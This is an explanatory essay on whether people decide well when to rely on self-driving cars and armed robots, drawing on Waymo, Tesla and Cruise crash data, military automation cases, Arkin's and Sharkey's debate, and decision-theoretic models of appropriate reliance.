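# Whether people will make good decisions about when to rely on self-driving cars and armed robots

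## The argument and the terms it needs

A self-driving car is a car whose software does some or all of the driving. An armed robot is a machine that carries a weapon and can move, search or fire with limited human control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* uses "robot" to mean a physical machine that moves and exerts force on its surroundings. Both machines fit that definition, and both can kill people when something goes wrong.

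These machines leave different amounts of work to people. Under *partial automation*, a car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. In *driverless operation*, nobody in the car has to supervise or take over. An *autonomous weapon*, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* quotes a nearly identical definition from a 2012 Pentagon document. A *decision-support system* is software that recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. The *operating conditions* of any of these systems are the places, weather, speeds and tasks for which its makers designed and tested it.

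A *reliance decision* is the choice a person or organisation has to make about whether to let a machine act, or whether to act on its output. They can rely on the machine too much or too little. For example, a driver can leave the steering to a car that cannot cope with roadworks, or switch off an emergency braking system that would have prevented a crash.

### The argument

Most safety engineering goes into the machines. Some writers suspect that reliance decisions will prove the more stubborn problem, and their suspicion amounts to something like this:

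Premise 1: Engineers can probably reduce the technical faults of self-driving cars and armed robots to an acceptable level.

Premise 2: Safe use also depends on people choosing well when to rely on these machines.

Premise 3: People make that choice inconsistently.

Conclusion: Human judgement may remain the weaker part of the combined system.

Premise 1 is a forecast that could be true for cars but false for weapons. Researchers can already compare the crash records of driverless cars with those of human drivers, but armed forces publish much less about how their systems perform.

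The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that people's decisions about when to rely on the machines will not improve as fast as the machines do. The second is that people will go on making those decisions. Driverless cars give some reason to doubt the second assumption, because a passenger with no steering wheel has nothing to supervise. But people at the company that runs the car still decide which streets and weather it drives in.

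### Who has made it

Colin Allen, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, deserve only part of the credit. Their book *Moral Machines* (2009) examined how far engineers could make machines sensitive to moral considerations.

In his New York Times essay *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen defended the project of building such machines. His main example does involve an unreliable human. A car detects that it has been parked outside a bar for some time and prompts its driver to prove they are sober, since Allen thought a responsible person would still have to supervise the car for the next five or ten years. A simple breathalyser lock could also stop a drunk driver, but it would strand someone who had drunk a little at dinner and now had a sick four-year-old in the back seat. Allen therefore wanted a system that could estimate the risk,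 permit an override and log it. Here a better machine helps to manage a person's shaky judgement, which is close to the opposite of the argument above.

Premise 3 came instead from one of Allen's critics, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who worried in an online forum on his essay *The Future of Moral Machines* that people would trust machines that merely appeared moral. Allen granted that people might be misled but suspected that this would cause less trouble than Coeckelbergh imagined. He also doubted that human supervision would last, because nobody could say who should supervise an empty delivery car and because the market might drive out supervised systems, which cost more. In *Wise machines?*, published the same year, Allen and Wallach did complain that people who cannot evaluate a machine's answers already trust it too much. But they had students and Wikipedia in mind, and their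 claim would need further evidence to apply to cars or weapons.

Allen later moved much closer. In a Carnegie Council interview that Wallach co-hosted, Allen recalled a paper in which the two had answered half a dozen criticisms of their book. The one they felt they had not dealt with came from Deborah Johnson, who asked why they concentrated on the autonomy of machines when people set the machines' tasks and work alongside them. Allen also said in the interview that some owners of self-driving cars had died because they did not understand what "self-driving" meant, and that a run of good experiences can lull users into assuming the next one will be good too.

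Karlan and Allen (2022) give the fullest statement of this later view in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*. They open with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while the employee supervising it was mostly looking at her phone. They say such a supervisor needs practical wisdom, which combines enough breadth of knowledge and skill to judge well in the domain with an awareness of one's own limits and those of the situation. A practically wise user knows when an algorithm will help and when it will hinder, and tests its limits before depending on it. Karlan and Allen also cite the US National Transportation Safety Board for the view that the combination of human, machine and company culture in Tempe was unsafe even if the algorithm was as safe as it could be. That is Premise 2, with Premise 1 granted for the sake of argument. But they think ordinary people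 can acquire this wisdom with enough training, so they do not draw the pessimistic conclusion. They blame Uber's designers for failing to plan for boredom and complacency.

Wallach fits the argument less well on weapons, because he rejects its starting point that the engineering will succeed. *Moral Machines Guru takes moral high ground on autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), reports that he has called autonomous weapons evil in themselves and has written that much of artificial intelligence rests on promises nobody can fulfil.

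The journalist Joshua Keating gives the most direct recent version of the argument, though only for military systems, in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). He writes that people take comfort in keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve the use of force. They picture someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly disbelieved a computer warning of American missiles. Keating thinks the bigger risk may be how the people working with these systems behave. His several cases, from 2023 to 2026, include an American plan to board a Chinese ship based on a false, AI-assisted intelligence report. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that there have always been bad analysts, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came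 from. These cases can support Premises 2 and 3, but they cannot show what would happen once the technical faults were mostly gone, because the machine's output or the data behind it was also wrong.

Keating also says that as automation spreads, total errors fall while the human share of them rises, and he treats this as part of automation bias. It is better kept separate, because the human share can rise even if people get no worse at deciding when to rely on the automation. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes a year, 80 from software faults and 20 from bad reliance decisions. If engineers cut the software crashes to 5 and people behave as before, total crashes fall to 25 and the human share rises from 20% to 80%.

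So the conclusion has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, poor decisions about when to rely on the machines will cause most of the remaining harm, even if safety improves enormously. On the strong reading, better machines make people's decisions worse. In the Carnegie Council interview, Wallach described one way this could happen: when a person and a machine fail together, people tend to blame the person and give the machine more autonomy, which makes its actions harder for the person to predict and leads to new breakdowns. The weak reading needs little proof beyond Premise 3, but the strong one needs evidence about how people change as their machines improve.

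### Who decides what

"Human judgement" covers at least three reliance decisions, made by different people at different times.

*An organisation decides to deploy.* Uber chose to test its cars on public streets in Tempe with one employee at the wheel. A defence ministry makes a comparable choice when it fields a drone that can pick its own targets. This decision determines how much is left for others to judge, and official rules may give little guidance on how to make it. The Pentagon's 2012 document called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over lethal force but, as the Arms Control Association points out, did not define "appropriate".

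*A user decides to switch the system on.* For example, a driver turns on partial automation at the start of a foggy motorway, or a commander activates an autonomous weapon over a particular valley for a particular hour. Users of a decision-support system face this choice again each time they decide whether to act on a recommendation. Users seldom start from neutral information. Brett Karlan told the University of Pittsburgh that technology companies' marketing material in effect becomes the handbook for using their products, which is a problem when that material is meant to sell the idea that the products are safe.

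*A supervisor decides whether to intervene.* The driver of a partly automated car must notice that it is drifting towards a barrier and take the wheel. An operator watching an armed robot must notice that it has targeted a farmer and call off the attack. Military writers describe this operator as "on the loop", able to stop the machine but not required to approve each step. Both supervisors have very little time to act. Yale Scientific reports Wallach's view that people are unlikely to keep up as autonomous robots compute and act faster. Times Higher Education's *Kant is my co-driver* raises a similar doubt about cars. It says that many people want the power to override the computer when a crash is imminent, which is when people perform worst.

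One person can hold two of these roles, as the driver of a partly automated car does. A failure in one role can also start in another. If a company has a single employee watch hours of uneventful road and her attention lapses, the lapse is partly a result of the company's reliance decision.

### Why "consistently" asks more than "usually"

People usually rely on machines without mishap, but this is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. According to Allen's 2011 essay, Google estimated that its test cars needed a human to intervene about once every 1,000 miles, and its goal was once every 1,000,000. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would need to intervene about twelve times a year at the first rate and once in about 83 years at the second. Even if she never looked up, her choice not to intervene would be correct for almost the entire distance and wrong only when the car needed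 her.

Meeting this demand repeatedly is harder still. A supervisor who makes the right call 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting 100 in a row right, if the occasions are independent. Real occasions are probably not independent. The same fog that interferes with the car's cameras also hides the obstacle from the driver.

Inconsistency can reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose two officers see the same recommended target and the same evidence, and work under the same rules. One approves the strike and the other refuses it. If the rules settle the case, one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence of good decisions, because an officer who approves every strike is consistent but provides no check. According to Premise 3, people do not consistently decide well. Doing so would mean relying more on the machine where it is dependable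 and less where it isn't, from one day to the next and from one person to another.

Premise 1 allows the machine an "acceptable" level of faults, and people should get the same allowance. If they were required to be perfect, Premise 3 would be true of every human activity and the argument would succeed by definition.

### Names for the errors

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined the basic terms in *Humans and Automation* (1997). *Use* is a person's voluntary choice to engage or disengage automation. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is neglecting it or relying on it too little, as when operators ignore an alarm that has often sounded for nothing. Both are mostly errors by users and supervisors. *Abuse*, which does not imply malice here, is an organisational error in which designers or managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the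 people who must work with the result.

Misuse can arise in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, as when an officer never opens the drone footage. *Automation bias* is giving a machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence, as when an officer watches the footage, sees children in the courtyard, and still believes the software's label of "military site". An observer who sees a driver glance away cannot call it complacent without knowing how often the car fails on that kind of road.

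The resulting mistakes also come in two forms. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong machine advice, such as striking a building that the software misidentified. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as failing to brake because no warning sounded.

*Algorithm aversion* is a form of disuse in which people reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement. A whole society could also reject machines that do better than people. In the 2011 forum, Allen relayed a scenario from Peter Norvig of Google in which robots drive half the cars on American highways and yearly deaths fall from about 42,000 to 31,000. Norvig asked whether the manufacturers would be rewarded or would face ten thousand lawsuits. If the lawsuits forced the cars out of use and people went back to driving, about 11,000 more people would die each year.

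John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), connected these errors to trust, an attitude they defined as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it, since a driver with too much to do may rely on a system she distrusts. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Trust above the system's capability tends to produce misuse, and trust below it tends to produce disuse. Lee and See added two finer measures, *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability. A driver who trusts the car equally on a dry motorway and in snow has poor resolution, even if her trust is about right on average. Specificity is how closely trust attaches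 to a particular function or moment. People build trust from what the automation does, how it works, and what its designers meant it for, so a user who knows only that the car has behaved well so far lacks the last two.

### Replies

One reply to the argument is that bad reliance comes from bad design, and that most of the errors would disappear if engineers built cars and weapons around the known habits of tired and trusting people. Another is that people can learn, and Allen has asked why Tesla drivers should not practise in simulators, as pilots must, on the situations where the software is likely to fail. The last is that people should rely heavily on a machine that is better than they are, despite lapses. The Week's *How killer robots will save us all* supports this reply by pointing to the people who already die on the roads and in war because of poor human decisions.

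## Performance records of the machines

The robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, are the longest public test of Premise 1. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo, about 89% of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or roughly three where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo produced these figures about its own cars, so its method needs a close look.

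### How to build the human benchmark

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, has required from operators of automated cars since 2021. Crash counts for human drivers come from police records, and their mileage comes from state traffic estimates.

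Crash records for self-driving cars and human drivers are not directly comparable. Companies have had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not, while about 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes. The adjusted rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo's cars, a reduction of 82%. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

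Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. If two drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as bad compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this mistake by counting crashed vehicles on both sides of the comparison.

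To account for location, Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. The comparison also includes little driving in snow, because none of Waymo's cities gets much of it.

### Which crashes fall, and by how much

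The peer-reviewed version of this comparison covers 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's researchers sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest drop where vehicles meet at intersections. Injury crashes of that type fell by 96%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 87% to 99%. No type showed a statistically significant increase. Waymo's newer figures, over almost five times the distance, look much the same:

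| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Knock-on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
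| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes have fallen least, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Usually another vehicle runs into the robotaxi, so better software can prevent only some of these crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that covers every company filing federal reports, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes between 2021 and 2024, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them.

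### An outside check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. It compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. The researchers read the written accounts of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and counted those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

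The results varied by city and crash type, and some were based on only a few crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. For collisions with cyclists, Waymo's estimated rate was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to well over three times that rate.

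The San Francisco comparison also depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo weights its figure towards the dense streets where its cars drive, while the Institute used the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on either benchmark, but the size of the advantage is much less certain than a single percentage suggests.

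Both the Institute's researchers and Jang relied on accounts written by the companies. Jang used a language model to pick out from those accounts the crashes that were serious enough to report. The model rejected 47% of the crashes in which the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, nearly always because the written account didn't mention the police. Teoh and colleagues found a similar but smaller problem, as police were involved in 16% of the incidents they had excluded as trivial. If that share held for Waymo's driverless cars, counting all of those incidents would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still about 44% below the human rate.

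Empty cars also lower the injury figures. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the Institute's sample had nobody aboard. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is injured. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an inflated airbag have also fallen by 82%. This suggests that empty cars account for little of the drop in serious collisions, even if they make the remaining ones less harmful.

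### Why deaths are hardest to compare

Fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, a human driver was involved in one about every 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have had about one fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the human rate would also have had none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the human rate implies about six fatal crashes, but a fleet with the same rate could have only three by chance. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

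With numbers this small, a single ambiguous case can change the result. According to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car in Dallas hit a man in August 2026 and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. Any count that ignores fault, as Waymo's does, would have to include a crash like this.

### Other companies' cars

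Safety records differ between companies, so Waymo's record is not evidence that other companies' driverless cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, while those of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, crashed significantly more often. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operation the same month.

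Tesla's record is harder to interpret. CBS News reported in *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) that the crashes occurred between June 2025 and January 2026, and that two caused minor injuries. The news site Electrek estimated that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles, or 57,000 miles per crash. Tesla's own figure for the average American driver is one minor crash every 229,000 miles. Electrek concluded that the robotaxis crash about four times as often as people, and Dagens repeated this conclusion in *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*.

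That conclusion is unreliable because the federal reports include bumps that drivers seldom report. The same article lists one crash per 98,000 miles for Waymo, which by this method would mean that Waymo's cars crash more than twice as often as human drivers, while the Institute's comparison is strong evidence of the opposite. Comparing Tesla with Waymo is fairer because both file the same reports, and Tesla looks worse in that comparison. But Tesla's 14 crashes are consistent with a true rate of one crash per about 34,000 to 105,000 miles, a range that just includes Waymo's figure.

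Remote human operators were driving in at least two of the crashes. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, one operator, called in to help, drove a car over a kerb into a metal fence, and another drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Until then, Tesla had asked regulators to keep parts of its crash data confidential. Later news reports mostly give raw counts. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, relays a count of eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's newest robotaxi service, but without the mileage there is no way to tell whether that is a high number.

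Avride, a smaller company, had 16 crashes while a safety monitor was in the driver's seat. Its cars changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to slow for stopped ones, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026, and Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. The company says its rate of incidents per mile has fallen steadily.

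### Recalls, and the school buses

A fleet with a good average record can still have a recurring fault. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because their software let them run into chains and gates. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. These recalls are software updates, so the cars don't need to go to a garage.

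School buses have been the most persistent problem. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the Austin school district documented 19 instances of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The cars had generally detected the bus and slowed or stopped, but Waymo had also programmed them to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that a waiting car could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

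Waymo updated the whole fleet in November 2025 and filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes one, drawing on the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

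NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether a fix for Waymo vehicles' school bus safety violations had worked, because most of the known violations came after it (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

None of the reported school-bus violations injured anyone, so they barely affect the crash statistics. They still count against Premise 1, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software and will tend to repeat the same mistake. One update is supposed to fix every car at once, but the first update evidently did not fix this problem. The only child known to have been hurt near a school was a girl hit by a Waymo in a separate incident in Santa Monica in January 2026, after she ran into the road. According to the company, the car had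 braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and her injuries were minor.

For cars, Premise 1 already looks true of one company on the surface streets of a few mostly warm cities, if "acceptable" means causing fewer injuries than human drivers now do. It is not yet known whether the premise holds on freeways, in snow, for most other companies, or under a stricter standard such as the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says it cannot yet calculate a rate for sober, attentive ones because nobody knows how many miles they drive. These findings do not apply to partial automation, where the driver is still part of the system.

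### Why weapons have no comparable record

Crashes of self-driving cars are easier to document accurately than attacks by armed robots. A crash leaves damaged cars and usually a witness, and a company has to report it. After an attack, often only the enemy can visit the site, and both sides have reasons to misrepresent what happened.

An army may not know how well its weapons worked, even when the debris falls on ground it controls. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that its Patriot missiles had stopped most of the Iraqi Scud missiles they engaged. *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that only about 9% of engagements had the strongest kind of evidence that a warhead was destroyed. The other 91% were not all misses, but the Army hadn't collected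 the data to tell which were.

Performance records also go out of date much faster for weapons than for self-driving cars, because an enemy studies the weapon and looks for ways to defeat it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit about 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later the figure was about 6%, because Russian forces had learned to jam it. Excalibur does not choose its own targets, but a weapon that does would face the same problem, along with decoys and disguises made to fool its recognition software.

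Sometimes nobody learns whether a decision was right. Suppose a drone kills a man who was digging beside a road at night. He may have been laying a mine or clearing a ditch, and if no one recovers the body or the spade, the attack cannot be counted as either right or wrong in a performance record.

### What automated weapons already do

Missile defence is the oldest case. US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980. It counts as an autonomous weapon by the definition used here because, once the crew switches it to automatic mode, it detects fast incoming objects by radar, tracks them and fires without another command. Its operating conditions are well suited to automatic fire, since an anti-ship missile leaves a crew only seconds to react and few harmless things over open sea move like one. The Patriot missile system also has an automatic mode, but it operates in airspace shared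 with friendly aircraft, and Patriot batteries shot down two of them in 2003.

Israel's military has long claimed that its Iron Dome system stops about 90% of the rockets it engages. The system does not fire at rockets it predicts will land on open ground, so the figure excludes them, even when the prediction is wrong. Outsiders have no complete record of launches and impacts to check the figure against.

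In Ukraine, developers have made small attack drones more autonomous because of jamming. The drones normally need a radio link to a pilot, and the link often fails as the drone descends towards its target. With the added software, the pilot locks on to a vehicle in the video feed, and the software tracks it and steers the drone into it even if the signal disappears. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this software raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This estimate comes from people close to the programmes, and no outside body has audited it.

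Even if the estimate is right, "successful" means that the drone hit the target its pilot chose, so these drones are not autonomous weapons. Some Russian drones may go further. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U can search for and select targets by itself. However, the agency was describing an enemy's weapon, and its claim doesn't include how often the V2U selects correctly.

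### Could a robot obey the laws of war better than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is identified with more certainty. Panic and revenge would not affect its actions. It could also combine more sources of information than a soldier and record abuses by the people around it. Arkin contrasted this with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating non-combatants.

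He also proposed a mechanism called an ethical governor, which sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It first checks the proposal against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules for the mission, and blocks the attack if it breaks any of them. If the attack passes, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and firing position that keep that harm within limits. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

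Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield and a founder of ICRAC, pointed out in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that a robot must be able to identify civilians before it can follow any rule about them. Sensors might detect a person, he wrote, but they could not tell a fighter out of uniform from a farmer with a rifle, or recognise that someone is trying to surrender. Programmers could not get a usable definition from the law either, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as a person who is not a combatant. Soldiers make these judgements using common sense and a feel for what other people intend.

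Software can pick out a tank or a person holding a rifle far better than it could in 2012. This weakens the part of Sharkey's case that rests on poor sensors. The part about meaning has held up, because a person's legal status can depend on what he is doing and why, and a sharper picture of a man with a rifle may not show either. Arkin's governor has the same problem because it relies on the label it is given. If a civilian is labeled a combatant, it will apply the rules for combatants to him.

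Arkin's argument is stronger than Sharkey's in narrower settings. He never proposed robots as general replacements for infantry, and where almost anything that moves in a certain way is a missile, a machine may already do better than a frightened crew. It is also reasonable to compare robots with soldiers, since Sharkey's hard cases are hard for people as well, but the only data are on soldiers. The survey of troops in Iraq is evidence that soldiers behave badly, but it doesn't measure how often a robot would mistake a farmer for a fighter.

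A fair test would show soldiers and software the same recorded scenes under the same time pressure, and a hostile team would then try to fool both. The true status of each person in the scenes would be established independently. No armed force has published such a test. Until someone does, Premise 1 has reasonable support for weapons that shoot at missiles, some support for drones that follow a vehicle a person has chosen, and very little for machines that must decide which people they may kill.

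## Theory: what a good reliance decision requires

Outcomes are a poor test of a reliance decision. A driver may hand control to a car that is far safer than she is and still be in one of the few crashes it causes. To judge whether people choose well, researchers need a standard that uses only what a person could have known beforehand. The usual standard comes from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. It compares the expected harm of different errors, which is the probability of each error multiplied by the harm it would do.

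### The rule

A person should rely on a machine when:

(machine's chance of error × cost of its error) + cost of checking < person's chance of error × cost of her error

The machine's chance of error here means the chance of a mistake that supervision doesn't catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervised car makes a serious mistake on 1 motorway journey in 10,000, its owner makes one on 1 in 4,000 when she drives, and either mistake costs £20,000. The expected cost per journey is £2 if the car drives and £5 if she does. If she would pay £1 per journey to avoid the effort of supervising, the car's total cost is £3, so she should let it drive. If she would pay £4, the total is £6, so she should drive herself.

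People also have to decide how much to check a machine's work. A check is worth making if it costs less than the chance of an error, times the chance that the check catches it, times the cost of the error. If a machine errs once in 1,000 uses, an error costs £10,000 and a check catches 80% of errors, each check is worth £8, so someone who can check for £5 should do so. If the error rate then halves, each check is worth only £4, and the same person should stop. People who check a machine less often after it improves are therefore not necessarily complacent.

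Both machines and people can also miss problems or raise false alarms. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine. The criterion uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, how much is lost by wrong decisions and gained by right ones, and the probability that there is a problem. A machine that makes fewer errors than a person can still be the worse choice if more of its errors are the more harmful kind.

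The rule does not determine whose harm counts. A commander who gives little weight to civilian deaths can follow it perfectly and still make terrible decisions. The rule also does not address the view that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however rarely it errs, because the rule compares only errors and the harm they cause.

### The error rate has to fit the situation

A machine can be better on average and worse today. In this invented example, a car and its driver could each make the same 10,000 trips:

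| | Clear days (9,000 trips) | Snow (1,000 trips) | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors if the car always drives | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Errors if the person always drives | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| Errors if the better one drives each day | 9 | 8 | 17 |

Someone who knew only the totals would always let the car drive, resulting in 29 errors. Taking the wheel whenever it snowed would cut that to 17.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to score people. The paper is about people accepting or rejecting software's recommendations, but its method also applies to the snow example. The *rational baseline* is the result of the better fixed policy, either always following the machine or always following the person, here 29 errors. The *rational benchmark* is the best result possible when choosing case by case with the information available,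 here 17 errors. Good choices can therefore prevent at most 12 errors.

They then divide a person's shortfall from the benchmark into *reliance loss*, which comes from relying on the machine too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from relying on it on the wrong occasions. A driver who never takes the wheel makes 12 more errors than the benchmark, all of them reliance loss. Another driver takes the wheel on one trip in ten, exactly as often as she should, but picks the trips at random. She can expect 30.5 errors, more than if she had never taken over. Her loss is entirely discrimination loss, the same weakness that Lee and See called poor resolution.

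Guo and colleagues developed this scoring because the common definition of appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, depends on hindsight. The definition also leads to contradictions. A person who does worse with a machine than the machine does alone seems to rely on it too little. But when researchers look for the source of the loss, they often find that she accepted wrong advice, which is relying on it too much under the same definition.

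Applying the rule to a particular situation requires a record of failures by situation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe such a record for a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. One category is a junction with traffic lights on a dry city street by day, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. In their hypothetical log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in that category and fails four times, twice by intervening needlessly and twice by not intervening when it should have. A record of only the total would not distinguish the two kinds of failure. They show mathematically that assessors who try to allow for missing detail by being cautious can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

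Intervening also makes it hard to tell whether the intervention was needed. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, it may have prevented a crash or there may have been no danger, so analysts have to simulate what the car would have done otherwise. A driver who grabs the wheel has no such simulation. She may take over needlessly for years and never find out, because she never sees the car handle those situations itself.

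### What a warning is worth

The value of a machine's warning depends on how common the thing it warns about is, which statisticians call the *base rate*. In an invented example, an army uses software to scan 10,000 people in a town, of whom 100 are combatants and 9,900 are civilians. The software flags 90% of the combatants, or 90 people, and 1% of the civilians, or 99 people. Only about 48% of the 189 people flagged are combatants, so an officer who attacked everyone flagged would attack more civilians than combatants.

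The software has nevertheless classified 98.9% of the town correctly, so its maker could honestly advertise it as almost 99% accurate. The same software would perform very differently in other places:

| Combatants among those scanned | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
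| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

A test on equal numbers of combatants and civilians would make the software look nearly perfect. An officer might then use it on a whole town, as Israel's military reportedly used a system called Lavender to find suspected militants in Gaza. To judge how likely a flagged person was to be a combatant, she would need to know what share of the town's people were combatants. That share is hard to estimate because it requires finding out who is a combatant, which is the software's task.

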